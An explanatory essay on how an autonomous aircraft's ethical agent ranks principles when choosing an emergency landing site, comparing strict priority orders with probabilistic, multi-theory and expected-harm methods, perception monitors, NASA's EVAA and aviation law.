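Suppose a policy gives property rank 2 and the agent's own aircraft rank 1. The aircraft can land in a wheat field, where it would break a fence and flatten some of the crop, or in a farmyard, where it would hit a parked tractor and be damaged itself.

| How the policy lists property | Wheat field | Farmyard | Agent's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| "do not damage property" | {2} | {2, 1} | wheat field |
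| separate principles for fences, crops and vehicles | {2, 2} | {2, 1} | farmyard |

A longer list of principles has changed which landing wins, even though the landings themselves are the same. Smith finds the same weakness in limits on small risks, where the result depends on how finely somebody divides the outcomes.

One reply is that engineers should divide principles only where there is a real ethical difference. Fences and crops may well differ this way, since a farmer can mend a fence in an afternoon but must wait a year for another crop. Dennis and Fisher raise the possibility of a hierarchy, in which a general concern such as safety contains narrower ones about whose safety is at stake. If fences and crops came under "property" and the agent counted property once, splitting the list would have no effect. But the agent would then treat a landing that ruined a fence, a crop and a barn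 as no worse than one that ruined only a fence.

Another reply is to give every principle its own rank, so that no plan could violate two principles of the same rank and there would be nothing to count. But somebody would have to decide whether crops outrank tractors, and that decision would determine where the aircraft landed. Measuring the damage, in money for example, avoids the counting problem more thoroughly, because £300 of damage to a fence and £500 of damage to wheat total £800 however many principles they fall under. However, it lacks the simplicity of a list that anybody can read.

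### Two contexts at once

Premise 5 fails when contexts overlap. In an example from Dennis and colleagues, the policy for context c₁ gives φ₁ rank 1 and φ₂ rank 2, while the policy for an overlapping context c₂ gives φ₁ rank 1 and φ₃ rank 2. Both policies make φ₁ the least serious, but neither compares φ₂ with φ₃. Their equal ranks do not make them a tie, because the ranks belong to different policies. If one plan violates φ₂ and another violates φ₃, the agent therefore cannot determine which plan is more ethical.

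Suppose, for example, that an aircraft lands short of fuel and its brakes fail on the runway, so the published policies for low fuel and brake failure both apply. People have rank 5 in one policy and rank 3 in the other, so the agent cannot simply pool the numbers, but it can combine the comparisons. A manned aircraft outranks people in one policy, and people outrank critical infrastructure in the other, so a manned aircraft outranks critical infrastructure even though neither policy compares them directly. Airport hardware and critical infrastructure both rank below people and above the agent's own aircraft, but the combined policy does not rank them against each other. If the aircraft had to hit either a runway light or a power line beside the airfield, the policy would not determine which.

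The general list might fill some of these gaps. It puts animals above property, for example, so it could settle a choice between nesting birds and runway lights, but not one between runway lights and power lines, which both count as property. The designers could also write a policy for every overlap beforehand, but five basic contexts already allow 26 overlaps of two or more. Two policies could also order the same pair of principles in opposite ways, and combining the policies would not resolve that conflict.

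With an incomplete order, the agent could still reject any plan that ranks below another. Sometimes several plans would remain, none ranked below any other, and the agent would need another way to choose between them. Uncertainty about context is a further problem, because an agent that cannot tell whether the aircraft has touched down also cannot determine whether moving ten metres to the left would endanger anybody.

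### The case for a strict order

The alternatives to ranking also have serious problems, so these objections make it look worse than it is. Given the annotations, a regulator, a pilot or the owner of the field can read the low-fuel policy and work out where the aircraft will go without running any software. Dennis and Fisher think this matters more for ethical decisions than for most others. People may accept an unexplained strange route from a satnav, but they are less likely to accept an unexplained violation of their privacy.

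Ranks are also easier to verify. Dennis and Fisher think multi-objective optimisation, in which software looks for the best trade-off between several quantities, makes decisions harder to inspect and check. For example, an earlier robot from Bristol Robotics Lab combined measures such as people's closeness to danger into a weighted sum and chose the option with the highest score. To verify it, Dennis, Fisher and Alan Winfield replaced the scores with logical comparisons of how severe each outcome was and whether a human or a robot would suffer it.

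A ranking also requires the designer to say only that death is worse than injury, not how much worse. In their 2025 paper, Kolker and colleagues give the example of a designer who scores an injury at −10 and a death at −100. Ten injuries are then exactly as bad as one death, which is probably not what the designer thinks. Any set of weights implies ratios like this between harms, including some that nobody noticed when choosing the numbers.

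The five premises cause few problems when the risks are similar in size and probability. If an aircraft is about equally likely to hit a person in one field and a shed in another, a strict order quickly gives the answer almost everybody would want. The ranking becomes unreliable when an unlikely or trivial harm to people has to be weighed against a likely and extensive harm to something else.

A strict ordering also depends on how clearly the agent can tell whether it is violating a principle. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) ranks obeying a shutdown instruction strictly above an AI system's task. It argues that this is more tractable than ranking broad principles such as helpfulness and harmlessness, because there is much less doubt about what counts as compliance. For an unmanned aircraft, "hand over control when the remote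 pilot asks" is similarly clear, but "do not harm people" is much less so, because the aircraft's actions usually carry only a chance of harm.

### Judging a choice by how it might turn out

The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson developed a procedure called hypothetical retrospection for choices with uncertain outcomes. The decision-maker imagines each way a choice could turn out and asks whether the choice would still seem justified in hindsight. Suppose somebody can have an apple or toss a coin for a holiday in Hawaii. If they toss and lose, they get nothing, but they can still defend the choice because they had an even chance of something far better than an apple. If they take the apple, they miss that chance, so the procedure recommends tossing the coin.

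The 2023 paper by Kolker and colleagues turns this into a program. Each possible outcome of an action provides an argument that the action was acceptable. An outcome of another action defeats that argument if the answer to both of these questions is yes:

1. Did this outcome violate a principle that the other outcome did not?
2. Was this action more likely to violate that principle than the other action?

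The program adds up the probabilities of each action's undefeated outcomes and picks the action with the highest total. The second question lets someone say, after an unlucky result, that they took the smaller risk.

This takes account of probability, so it seems to suit the aircraft's choice between the grass and the greenhouse. The result depends on how the program treats the two principles. The table compares three versions as the chance of hitting a walker on the grass rises.

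| How the program treats people and property | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100 | 99 in 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| two separate principles, neither ranked higher | grass | grass | grass |
| people in a higher class than property | greenhouse | greenhouse | greenhouse |
| one scale, with hitting a person as bad as losing 1,000 greenhouses | grass | greenhouse | greenhouse |

When neither principle ranks higher, the program lands on the grass even if it will almost certainly hit somebody. The greenhouse landing always destroys property, so its only outcome is defeated and its total is 0. The grass landing has a total of 0.01 even when the chance of hitting somebody is 99%, because there is still a 1% chance that it harms nothing.

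The version that puts people in a higher class uses what Kolker and colleagues call utility classes, where any harm in a higher class counts as immeasurably worse than any harm in a lower one. This restores lexical priority, so the aircraft always chooses the greenhouse. They recognise the difficulty, noting that higher classes take priority "no matter how remote their probabilities", and that giving up a lifetime's supply of apples for a tiny chance of a holiday is much harder to justify than giving up one apple for an even chance.

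The choice changes as the risk grows only under the single scale. Hitting somebody counts as 1,000 times as bad as losing the greenhouse, so the choice changes when the chance of hitting somebody passes one in 1,000. But this scale requires a number like 1,000, which ranking the principles was supposed to make unnecessary.

Kolker and colleagues' own test has the same sensitivity. A university library's software can recommend a useful book to a student, but only by using other students' borrowing records. The recommendation raises the student's chance of passing a test from 0.30 to 0.54, with a 0.05 chance that the other students discover their records were used. If that discovery is as bad as passing is good, the program recommends the book. If it is five times as bad, the program does not, because the expected value of recommending falls to 0.29, just below the 0.30 for making no recommendation.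 If discovery were placed in a higher class than passing, the program would not recommend the book, however small the chance of discovery.

The program also needs a list of possible outcomes with probabilities, which the 2023 version assumes is already available, and the number of outcomes can grow quickly. Kolker and colleagues warn that combining incompatible ethical theories can lead to a "worst of both worlds" solution.

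Their 2025 paper extends the method to sequences of actions, which helps with risks that build up. In its main example, Hal has lost his insulin and could steal some from a neighbour, Carla, who may need it herself. If he waits, he has a 60% chance of dying in each of the next two hours, or 84% overall. A program that looked only one hour ahead would underestimate the danger. The same approach would let an aircraft assess the footbridge and the campsite together. However, the method also lets designers rank whole ethical theories in order of priority, so the problem of strict priority can return at that level.

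### A drone between a missile and a factory

In *Embedded ethics*, Bonnemains, Saurel and Tessier (2018) keep several ethical theories separate and compare their verdicts. In their example, an allied drone has orders to destroy a missile launcher that threatens an important ammunition factory. Before the drone can do so, the launcher fires a missile at a supply shed near some civilians. The drone can fly into the missile's path, which saves the civilians but destroys the drone and leaves the factory in danger. Or it can destroy the launcher, which saves the factory but lets the missile harm the civilians.

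They describe the dilemma using four facts, each either good or bad: whether the civilians are safe, whether the drone is intact, whether the launcher is destroyed and whether the factory is safe. They then apply three theories. Their utilitarian theory compares the consequences. Their deontological theory considers only whether the decision is good, neutral or bad in itself. The doctrine of double effect requires that the decision is not bad in itself, that it does not use bad means to reach good ends, and that its bad effects are in proportion to the good ones.

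| Theory | Block the missile | Destroy the launcher |
|---|---|---|
| utilitarian, with no order between people and goods | undetermined | undetermined |
| utilitarian, with people above goods | acceptable | unacceptable |
| deontological | acceptable | acceptable |
| double effect | unacceptable | depends on how effects are combined |

The utilitarian theory can't settle the drone's choice until somebody ranks people above goods. Bonnemains and colleagues admit that this order is subjective and could lead to questionable conclusions, because any harm to people then outweighs any harm to goods, "whatever the magnitude". The order and this disregard for magnitude are the first two premises behind Ethan's ranking. The deontological theory doesn't help the drone choose, because the researchers assume that both decisions are good in themselves.

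The last entry in the table depends on how proportionality is tested when a decision has several good effects. If the drone destroys the launcher, the bad effect is harm to civilians, and the good effects are an intact drone, a completed mission and a safe factory. The researchers assume that harming the civilians is in proportion to saving the factory, but not to saving the drone. One test requires each bad effect to be in proportion to at least one good effect. The decision is acceptable under this test because saving the factory meets the requirement. The other test requires each good effect to have at least one bad effect in proportion to it. The decision is unacceptable under this test because the drone's survival, a minor benefit, is counted as a good effect and has no bad effect in proportion to it.

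An operator who saw the whole table would learn that the choice is disputed and which assumption each verdict depends on. Bonnemains and colleagues suggest that a machine could present such arguments to a human operator who shares control. An aircraft that has lost its radio link would still have to choose and would need a rule for combining the verdicts. The method also assumes that every fact is certain.

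Double effect also forbids the drone from blocking the missile, because its own destruction is the means of saving the civilians. Bonnemains and colleagues think this is a fault in the doctrine as they modelled it, since people might well expect a machine to sacrifice itself for a human life. Ethan's concrete policies for low fuel and brake failure avoid this fault because they rank the aircraft last.

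## How the aircraft knows what a landing would harm

The annotation for "land on the empty public road" lists two principles, critical infrastructure and the 500-foot rule. The agent cannot check whether that list is correct or whether the road is empty.

Whoever writes that annotation has to know that the grey strip is a road and not a canal, that nobody is on it, including under the trees or beneath a bridge, and that it will still be empty at touchdown, which requires a prediction. A camera pointing straight down from 120 metres with a 90-degree field of view covers 120 metres of road in each direction. A car travelling at 50 kilometres an hour crosses that distance in under nine seconds. An aircraft that takes a minute to glide down would need information about traffic more than 800 metres away.

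### One missing label

Suppose the planner misses a cyclist riding in the shade along the road. As before, the numbers in brackets are the ranks of the principles at risk.

| Landing site | Annotation the agent receives | Correct annotation |
|---|---|---|
| Field with power lines | {4, 3, 2, 1} | {4, 3, 2, 1} |
| Field with people | {5, 2} | {5, 2} |
| Public road | {4, 2} | {5, 4, 2} |

Because of a single omission in the annotations, the agent picks the road and may hit the cyclist. With the correct annotations, it would have chosen the power lines, and the road would have come last because it ties with the field of people at rank 5 and is worse at rank 4.

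Every checked property still holds, because the formulas concern the agent's beliefs. The agent does not believe that its plan endangers people, so the formula for harming people holds automatically. The formula for infrastructure holds if both untried plans risk harming infrastructure or people, and both do. The exhaustive search over anonymous plans also includes this exact set of annotations, with the road as the right answer.

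Mistakes about people matter most, since rank 5 overrides everything below it. False alarms also do damage. If the planner mistook a shadow on the road for a cyclist, the aircraft would fly into the power lines unnecessarily. The agent looks for the plan with the least serious violations, so among many sites it will tend to favour those where the planner has missed a hazard.

### Reading the ground from a picture

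Emergency-landing systems usually get their information from an onboard camera. In semantic segmentation, a neural network assigns every pixel of an image to a category such as road, tree or person. Another program then searches for areas where a landing would be harmless and ranks them.

An early system with all these parts dates from 2022, when Guerin, Delmas and Guiochet (2022), in *Evaluation of Runtime Monitoring for UAV Emergency Landing*, trained a network on 200 photographs taken about 50 metres above cities. (UAV stands for unmanned aerial vehicle.) Their program excludes any spot with a road, car or building inside a safety radius of two metres, which it enlarges by a factor of 1.7 in case the drone's height or camera angle is slightly wrong. It groups the remaining spots into a few candidates and gives each a hazard score:

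hazard = 0.5 × (what the patch contains) + 0.5 × (how close it is to forbidden ground)

The program scores the contents of a landing site as 0 for low vegetation, 1 for people, 2 for unidentified background and 3 for trees. People score lower than trees because this drone comes down under a parachute, while a tree may hide anything. This ranking is a judgement about which harms matter, made in a component that is supposed only to report what is on the ground. If a planner used this program and passed only the best few candidates to Ethan, part of the ethical choice would be made before Ethan compared them.

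Pinkovich, Matalon and colleagues (2022), in *Finding a Landing Site on an Urban Area*, point out that a drone sees more ground from high up but misses small objects, such as a phone booth. Their drone starts high, picks out promising areas, and descends to look at them again, updating the probability that each cell of a two-metre grid is fit for landing. They warn against treating successive looks at a cell as independent evidence. This approach suits a drone that can climb away from a bad site, but an aircraft gliding without power loses the option of other landing sites as it descends.

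### Rejecting doubtful zones

A segmentation network can be wrong without its output indicating any uncertainty. Guerin's group therefore added a runtime monitor, a separate check that can reject a candidate landing site during the flight. If the monitor rejects the best candidate, the program tries the next. If it rejects them all, the drone stops its motors and opens the parachute where it is.

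The group's first version appears in Guerin, Delmas and Guiochet (2021), in *Certifying Emergency Landing for Safe Urban UAV*. It runs the network ten times on the same patch, each time switching off some of its connections at random. Answers that vary widely indicate doubt. The monitor accepts that a pixel is not road only if

μ + 3σ ≤ 0.125,

where μ is the pixel's average score for "road" over the ten runs and σ is the standard deviation. A blind guess among the network's eight categories would score 0.125. On a photograph taken at sunset, unlike anything in the training set, the network overlooked much of the road. The monitor flagged a large part of what the network had missed, but by no means all of it.

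In 2022 the group found that a simpler check did about as well. The network normally works on a shrunken image, because a full-size one takes it about a minute. The simpler monitor runs the network again at full resolution, but only on the patch around each candidate. This added about two seconds per image, against about 35 when combined with the repeated runs. Guerin and colleagues tested it on 70 images, first as taken and then with artificial faults:

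| Images | Unsafe zones rejected | Safe zones rejected | Reduction in hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| as taken | 82% | 11% | 0.65 |
| altered brightness | 86% | 17% | 0.54 |
| fog | 66% | 20% | 0.43 |
| motion blur | 94% | 51% | 0.35 |

The last column compares the whole system with opening the parachute on the spot, on a scale where 1 is the largest possible improvement. A high rejection rate is not enough, because a monitor can also reject safe zones. With motion blur, the monitor rejected nearly every unsafe zone but also half the safe ones, so the drone gained less from having a landing system. The group concluded that the monitors of the time were not robust enough for safety-critical use.

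These rates also show how little a clean annotation may mean. Suppose 30% of the candidate zones in a city are really unsafe. Once the monitor has accepted a zone in good conditions, the chance that it is unsafe is

(0.3 × 0.184) / (0.3 × 0.184 + 0.7 × 0.895) = 0.081,

or about 8%. In fog it is about 16%. Ethan would receive the same clean list in both cases. And if all five candidates below the aircraft were unsafe, the monitor would still accept at least one of them 64% of the time, assuming its errors were independent.

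### Is a road the best place to land or the worst?

In the low-fuel emergency the agent prefers the road. The 2021 study by Guerin and colleagues concludes that an emergency-landing system for cities should "avoid roads at all costs". Their case is a seven-kilogram drone, about a metre across, that delivers defibrillators from a height of 120 metres. They graded what could happen on the ground from 1 (negligible) to 5 (several deaths):

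| Outcome | Severity |
|---|---|
| an accident involving vehicles on the ground | 5 |
| injury to people on the ground | 4 |
| a fire after the crash | 3 |
| collision with infrastructure | 3 |
| collision with a parked vehicle | 2 |

A parachute reduces the severity of landing on a person from 4 to 2. It does not reduce the severity of landing on a busy road, where even a gentle landing can cause a crash that kills several people. So with a parachute, this drone should land in the field with people in it rather than on a busy road.

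The two rankings do not strictly conflict, because one concerns a busy road and the other an empty one. But the aircraft has to tell them apart with its sensors, and the 2021 system could not. Its training images had labels for roads and cars but none for how busy a road was, so the program had to forbid landing on any road. That rule is sensible for a light drone with a parachute over a city with parks, but it could be a bad one for a heavier aeroplane over farmland, which may have no other long, flat surface within reach.

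A more recent system, described in *Vision-Based Risk Aware Emergency Landing for UAVs in Complex Urban Environments* (de la Torre-Vanegas, Soriano-García and colleagues, 2025), tries to identify busy roads from traffic it has observed. It assigns each category of ground a risk value, from 0 for grass to 4 for vehicles and pedestrians. A "risk memory" keeps the highest value the drone has recorded at each point, so a stretch of road stays marked as dangerous after a car has driven off it. The drone then heads for the point with the lowest weighted sum of risk and distance.

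They tested this with a simulated drone moving over real aerial video, in four urban scenes with 100 trials for each set-up. Between 90% and 100% of the landings succeeded, compared with 45% to 86% when the drone chose a spot at random. The measure of success is fairly generous, because a landing counted if no high-risk pixel lay within half a metre. Nobody had marked the true hazards in the video, so the team identified them by segmenting the view from a virtual camera at 30 metres. If the network missed a pedestrian from that height, a landing on that person could still have counted as a success.

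The memory is also short, because it begins only when the emergency does. In one scene with moving traffic, a landing took 17 seconds on average. If cars pass at random, at an average of one every two minutes, the drone has about an 87% chance of seeing none in 17 seconds. In one published illustration, the drone chooses a road that de la Torre-Vanegas and colleagues call valid and safe because it was free of traffic "at that moment".

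### Counting expected deaths

Aviation regulators usually describe danger in terms of risk, which includes how likely a harm is. The Joint Authorities for Rulemaking on Unmanned Systems, an international group of regulators, publishes the Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA) procedure. *Risk Assessment for Autonomous Landing in Urban Environments using Semantic Segmentation* (Loera Ponce, Mercado-Ravell and colleagues, 2024) quotes SORA's definition of risk as the frequency of an occurrence combined with its severity. SORA covers deaths on the ground, deaths in the air and damage to critical infrastructure.

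An operator works through SORA before the flight. In the 2019 version, the steps are roughly these:

1. Find the ground risk class from the drone's size and energy and from who is below. For a drone up to a metre across, flying out of its pilot's sight, the class is 3 over sparsely populated land, 5 over a populated area and 8 over a crowd. Find a similar class for the risk of hitting other aircraft.
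2. Lower the ground class if something reduces the number of people at risk or softens the impact, or if there is an effective emergency plan.
3. Combine the two classes into a level of assurance.
4. Meet the safety requirements for that level, with evidence to match.

The defibrillator drone started in ground class 6, and none of the standard reductions applied over a city. Guerin's group proposed that choosing a landing site in flight should count as reducing the number of people at risk. Loera Ponce's group thinks it could count as part of the emergency plan, depending on national law.

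SORA helps decide whether a flight may take place but does not choose a landing site. The same idea of risk can be applied to sites by multiplying the chance of an accident at each one by the number of deaths it would cause. Suppose a drone with a parachute can reach either a park with a few people or a road with no car in sight. The figures for this example are invented.

| | Park | Road by day | Road at 3 a.m. |
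|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of hitting somebody, or of a car arriving | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.001 |
| Chance that this is fatal | 0.02 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Average deaths if it is | 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Expected deaths | 0.0016 | 0.006 | 0.00015 |

Assume the park is just as risky at night. To minimise expected deaths, the drone should land in the park by day and on the road at 3 a.m. What a strict ranking recommends depends on when the planner lists people as being at risk:

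| Rule for annotations | Park | Road | By day | At 3 a.m. |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| list any chance of harm | {5} | {5, 4} | park | park |
| list chances of 5% or more | {5} | {4} | road | road |

Each rule gives the same landing site day and night, because the annotation leaves out what changes between them. The first rule sends the drone to the park, even though a landing there at night has more than ten times the expected deaths of one on the road. The second sends it to the road, where a daytime landing has nearly four times the expected deaths of one in the park.

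Because this comparison has deaths on both sides, it doesn't require anyone to decide how many power lines are worth a life, but a choice that includes a substation would. The calculation also needs a figure for every entry in the table, and a poor guess about traffic at 3 a.m. would distort its result just as a missed cyclist distorts Ethan's. However, the calculation can account for a sensor's known error rate, so a zone that the monitor accepted in fog would count as riskier than one it accepted on a clear day.

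### Degrees of danger

Fuzzy logic also goes beyond yes-or-no labels, by letting a statement be true to a degree between 0 and 1. *A Fuzzy Approach to the Specification, Verification and Validation* uses it to rate ethical risk. In its example, a patient refuses medicine from a care robot. The robot rates the severity of the illness and the patient's mental state from 0 to 10, converts each number into degrees of categories such as "high" or "bad", and applies rules to find the risk of physical harm. It accepts the refusal if the risk is low, tries again later if the risk is medium, and tries again at once if the risk is high.

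The paper then turns the rules into a Petri net, a diagram of circles and bars that shows which rules can trigger which others. By following every route through the diagram, a program can find rules that contradict one another, form loops, repeat each other or lead nowhere. The robot's rules passed this check, but a comparison with a reference model drawn up with experts showed that the rules left out the long-term consequences of missing the medicine. After the repair, one of two test cases still failed because "try again later" was true only to a degree of 0.64, and the experts wanted a degree above 0.7.

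The comparison with experts could help with a landing policy, because it can expose a factor that the programmers forgot, provided the experts remember it. Fuzzy degrees would help less with the road. A road with one car every ten minutes is busy to a small degree, but that degree is not the probability that a car will arrive in the next 17 seconds. The inputs are also still assumed to be correct. At publication only the risk-rating part of the system was running, and nobody had tried it on an aircraft.

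### Asking a general AI model

A network trained on eight categories has no category for a frozen lake. General AI models that accept pictures as well as text can recognize far more kinds of things. *Drones that Think on their Feet* (Ortiz, Agrawal and colleagues, October 2025) tested whether such models could judge landing surfaces, using a simulated drone over a detailed model city with moving cars and pedestrians. Ordinary software finds flat surfaces in the camera image and sends up to five cropped pictures to the AI model, which ranks them. The drone flies to the top-ranked site, and the model examines a close-up before the drone descends.

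The prompt defines a safe site as flat, clear of people, and clear of obstructions such as air ducts, cars and rubble. The model must ignore shadows and surface patterns unless they clearly show a hazard. If no surface is perfectly safe, it must choose "the one with the lowest risk", and it may never refuse. The prompt doesn't rank the three conditions, so if one roof has rubble on it and another has a person, the model must decide which is worse. Ethan's ranks were written to settle that decision in advance.

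The first tests used a clear roof and a cluttered one, in two different places. The table gives the share of 20 trials in which each model ranked the clear roof first and then, in a separate test, confirmed from close up that it was safe.

| Model | Ranked first (place 1, place 2) | Confirmed (place 1, place 2) | Seconds per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 100%, 100% | 100%, 100% | 25.8 |
| GPT-5 mini | 100%, 100% | 95%, 75% | 15.2 |
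| GPT-5 nano | 20%, 100% | 100%, 20% | 16.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100%, 100% | 100%, 100% | 3.8 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 100%, 100% | 90%, 20% | 7.2 |
| InternVL 2.5 | 100%, 100% | 100%, 100% | 8.6 |

Most of the failures were false alarms. Mistral's model, for example, kept mistaking a roof for a brick or stone wall.

The harder test used GPT-5 and started the drone at 20 points across the city, with no obvious right answer. Fifteen landings (75%) were safe, all on open rooftops. With so few trials, the true rate could plausibly be from about 50% to 90%. Two landings were on roofs crowded with ventilation equipment and two were on highways. In the remaining run, the model kept rejecting sites until the drone ran out of attempts and had to land. It rejected the last site because it mistook some pipes for birds.

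One run shows the problem with choosing a surface because it looks "empty." GPT-5 ranked a highway first because it was flat and had no traffic, though it noted a risk from oncoming vehicles. A car had appeared by the time the drone arrived, so the model called off the landing. The same thing happened on the fourth attempt. On the fifth, the model chose the highway with a car already on it, the car happened to leave, and the drone landed. The team mentions an explicit instruction to avoid highways, but the published prompt contains none. They suggest that future prompts tell the model to reject any surface with a high future risk.

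AI models have improved a great deal since 2025, so the mistakes about pipes and brick walls are probably out of date. But better vision alone does not reveal a car that is still round the bend. Speed also matters, because each attempt needs two answers, which together took GPT-5 nearly a minute, and the safe landings needed 2.2 attempts on average. An aeroplane out of fuel does not have that long, though a drone that can hover may.

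Ortiz and colleagues already leave the flying to conventional software. An engineer could narrow the model's job further by asking it only to list what each landing might harm, and let an agent like Ethan compare the lists. A model checker could then still examine the comparison, though not the lists.

### NASA's moral compass

NASA developed a system that seems similar to Ethan, called the Expandable Variable Autonomy Architecture (EVAA). One of its components, the Moral Compass, decides which safety task controls the aircraft. EVAA grew out of a system that takes over from a fighter pilot at the last moment to keep the plane from hitting the ground. According to NASA, that earlier system has saved 11 F-16 pilots.

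Mark Skoog, who led the work, explained the design in Aviation Week's podcast *Giving Autonomous Aircraft a Moral Compass* (2021). Separate monitors detect different dangers, such as terrain and other aircraft. Each monitor calculates how bad the consequences would be if it were not given control, and the Moral Compass gives control to the one with the highest figure. Skoog compares this to a driver who must either run over a cat or go off a cliff, and who weighs the two outcomes and chooses the less serious one.

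Both designs keep the values separate from the mechanism that applies them, so an inspector can examine each on its own. EVAA compares one weighted figure for each danger, whereas Ethan compares plans rank by rank. An EVAA designer could imitate a strict ranking by giving people a very large weight. Skoog's description doesn't require that, and NASA says the Moral Compass works by "weighing the odds of safety", which suggests that likelihood affects the decision.

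EVAA does not seem to have completed flight tests with any such ranking. In May 2021 the podcast's hosts expected flights later that year, and Warwick's *DOD, FAA To Test Trusted Aircraft Autonomy Software* reported a plan to use two unmanned aircraft that combine wings with four lifting rotors. The pandemic disrupted this plan, and the project's report, *Resilient Autonomy in the Face of Adversity* (2021), describes a switch from flight tests to linked simulators. NASA has since announced the project's end in *Resilient Autonomy Ends, Autonomy Research Ongoing*. The simulator results for avoiding mid-air collisions were good. The forced-landing software was at least as safe as a human pilot flying by sight, but this result was for rural and wilderness areas, where an empty field is much easier to find than in a city.

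A regulator, or whoever else has authority over the area, would supply the weights as "rules of behavior". Skoog emphasised that the architecture does not set them. Graham Warwick, one of the hosts, imagined a delivery drone crossing open country in Oklahoma under one set of rules and picking up another, on noise and privacy, as it entered the airspace over Tulsa.

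## Who decides the order

In Skoog's design, an authority over the airspace supplies the values, whereas the Liverpool researchers proposed the order for their prototype themselves. Dennis and colleagues credit the retired navigator and the private pilot with helping to shape the three emergencies, but not with the ranks. They don't mention input from a regulator or from people who live under flight paths.

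That is reasonable for a demonstration, but an aircraft in service needs a better source for the order, because its agent cannot correct a bad one. Dennis and Fisher hold "the developer or deployer" responsible, which leaves open how the two should share that responsibility. Suppose a manufacturer writes a low-fuel policy for farmland, and an operator who may never have read it chooses to fly the aircraft over a city. One workable division would make the manufacturer responsible for how the ranking makes the aircraft behave, and the operator responsible for flying only where the ranking is suitable.

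### Designers and operators

Designers know which events the planner can detect and how the comparison rule will treat them. An outsider might not realise that a policy that separates busy roads from empty ones is useless if the sensors cannot tell them apart. It is also easier to check one order for a whole fleet than a different order for each customer.

But designers work for companies with their own interests. Liao, Slavkovik and van der Torre (2018), in *Building Jiminy Cricket*, name liability and public image among a manufacturer's concerns, and either could influence the ranks. Designers also bring the values of their own society. Charisi, Dennis and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems*, warn of "cultural imperialism" when a product made in one region carries that region's ethics into another. For example, the general list puts animals above property, but cattle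 are also property to a herder who keeps his savings in them.

*Engineering Moral Machines*, by Fisher, List and colleagues, raises the same worry and concludes that companies must not design moral machines without expert input and public scrutiny. Fisher and Slavkovik, who co-wrote it, also helped to build the Ethan prototype, so two of Ethan's designers would not want a manufacturer to rank the principles alone.

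Their wish for public scrutiny conflicts with their wish to keep the aircraft's policy private from the planner. Publishing the policy would make it easier to slant the annotations, but that risk seems worth taking, since people can hardly object to a ranking they have never seen. Something other than secrecy would then have to protect against slanted annotations. Charisi and colleagues describe an "ethical black box" that records a machine's internal states for accident investigators. On an aircraft, it could store every annotation the agent received, so that an investigator could compare them with what was on the ground.

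Operators could set the order, since they know where the aircraft flies and what it carries. For a care robot, Charisi and colleagues suggest letting users adjust some ethical settings, such as how much privacy they want, though many users would probably keep the default. That works because the privacy at stake is the user's own. When an aircraft crashes, much of the harm may fall on strangers, and an operator who paid for the aircraft would have a reason to rank it above strangers' property. Liao and colleagues think users can be free to order a system's values if the system is not safety-critical, but an aircraft is safety-critical. An operator could still reasonably rank losses that fall only on the operator, such as the loss of the aircraft or its cargo.

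### What the law already ranks

A regulator can impose the same order on every manufacturer and operator, and in a democracy it answers, at least indirectly, to the people on the ground. It could also build on aviation law, which already ranks some considerations above others.

Thomas Dubot, of the French aerospace laboratory ONERA, reviewed the Rules of the Air with unmanned aircraft in mind in *Proceedings of the 1st Workshop on Rights and Duties of Autonomous Agents* (edited by Boissier, Bonnet and Tessier, 2012). By his summary, an aircraft must not endanger people or property, and an aircraft in distress has priority over all other traffic. A pilot may also depart from the rules in the interest of safety. This emergency power puts safety above the traffic rules, as Ethan's intruder policy does when it treats a collision as worse than a breach of the turn-right rule.

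The power less clearly covers saving an empty aircraft. The low-fuel policy ranks following the 500-foot rule above preventing damage to the aircraft. If "safety" means the safety of people, that order fits the law, because nobody is on board.

The law does not settle whether a person or a power line matters more, since the basic rule names people and property together. Another rule requires an aircraft over a congested area to fly high enough to land in an emergency without hurting people on the ground. An aircraft that glides ten metres forward for each metre it descends would need to be at least 250 metres above the centre of a town five kilometres wide to reach the edge. If every aircraft followed this rule and every glide went as planned, the agent would rarely have to choose between people and anything else.

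German road law goes further in ranking harms. Charisi and colleagues report the transport ministry's plan for a basic ethical policy for cars. Under the plan, a car should always damage property rather than injure a person and must not classify people by features such as age or size, and the manufacturer is ultimately liable. An ethics commission in 2017 and a law in 2021 then put human life first and barred weighing people by their personal traits.

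Ethan's published policies would probably satisfy both principles. They put people above property, and their annotations contain no information about age or sex. The brake-failure policy does rank a collision with a manned aircraft above one with people on the ground, but that distinction is based on people's location rather than their personal characteristics. However, the German principles would leave most of the order open. They do not determine whether critical infrastructure ranks above a parked aircraft, or how small a risk to a person must be before the certain loss of a greenhouse outweighs it.

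European aviation has no comparable ranking for aircraft. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has studied the ethics of how AI affects the people who work with it. *Ethics for AI in Aviation* (Berlenga, 2025) reports the agency's survey of aviation professionals, which treats AI as a tool and explicitly excludes the ethics of AI as a moral agent. The survey described eight hypothetical uses of AI, such as monitoring a pilot's body, assigning crews to flights and helping pilots to abandon a landing, but none was a drone emergency. Two thirds of the respondents rejected at least one of them.

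Slides published by ICAO, the United Nations aviation agency, report the professionals' views on who should be in charge in six of the cases. Depending on the case, between 80.5% and 98.3% of respondents wanted regulation, and between 52% and 77% wanted EASA to do the oversight. Berlenga says EASA will use the findings in its guidance and in its rulemaking on trustworthy AI. This is good evidence that people in the industry want a regulator to act, but it doesn't show how they would want the regulator to rank a road and a power line.

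### Dubot's eight rules

Dubot went on to propose a ranking of his own, under the name "dronoethics". He doubted that the existing rules would be enough, citing an estimate that only 30% of the regulations for manned aircraft apply unchanged to unmanned ones. His aircraft would follow eight rules, shortened here:

1. Do not injure people, or let them be injured without using the controls meant to prevent it.
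2. Stay in contact with authorised people and obey them.
3. Protect yourself and all other property.
4. Behave predictably.
5. Follow the priority and emergency rules towards other traffic.
6. Know your identity and status, and report them honestly.
7. Do not significantly reduce the performance of the air traffic system.
8. Keep a complete record of your actions.

Rule 1 overrides rule 2, and both override rule 3. Any of the first three overrides rules 4, 5 and 7. In the low-fuel emergency, rule 1 excludes the field with people, so Dubot's aircraft would avoid it, as Ethan does. Rule 3 does not help the aircraft choose between the road and the power lines, because it ranks the aircraft and everybody else's property equally. The aircraft would then follow rule 4 and choose whichever site was in its pre-programmed plans.

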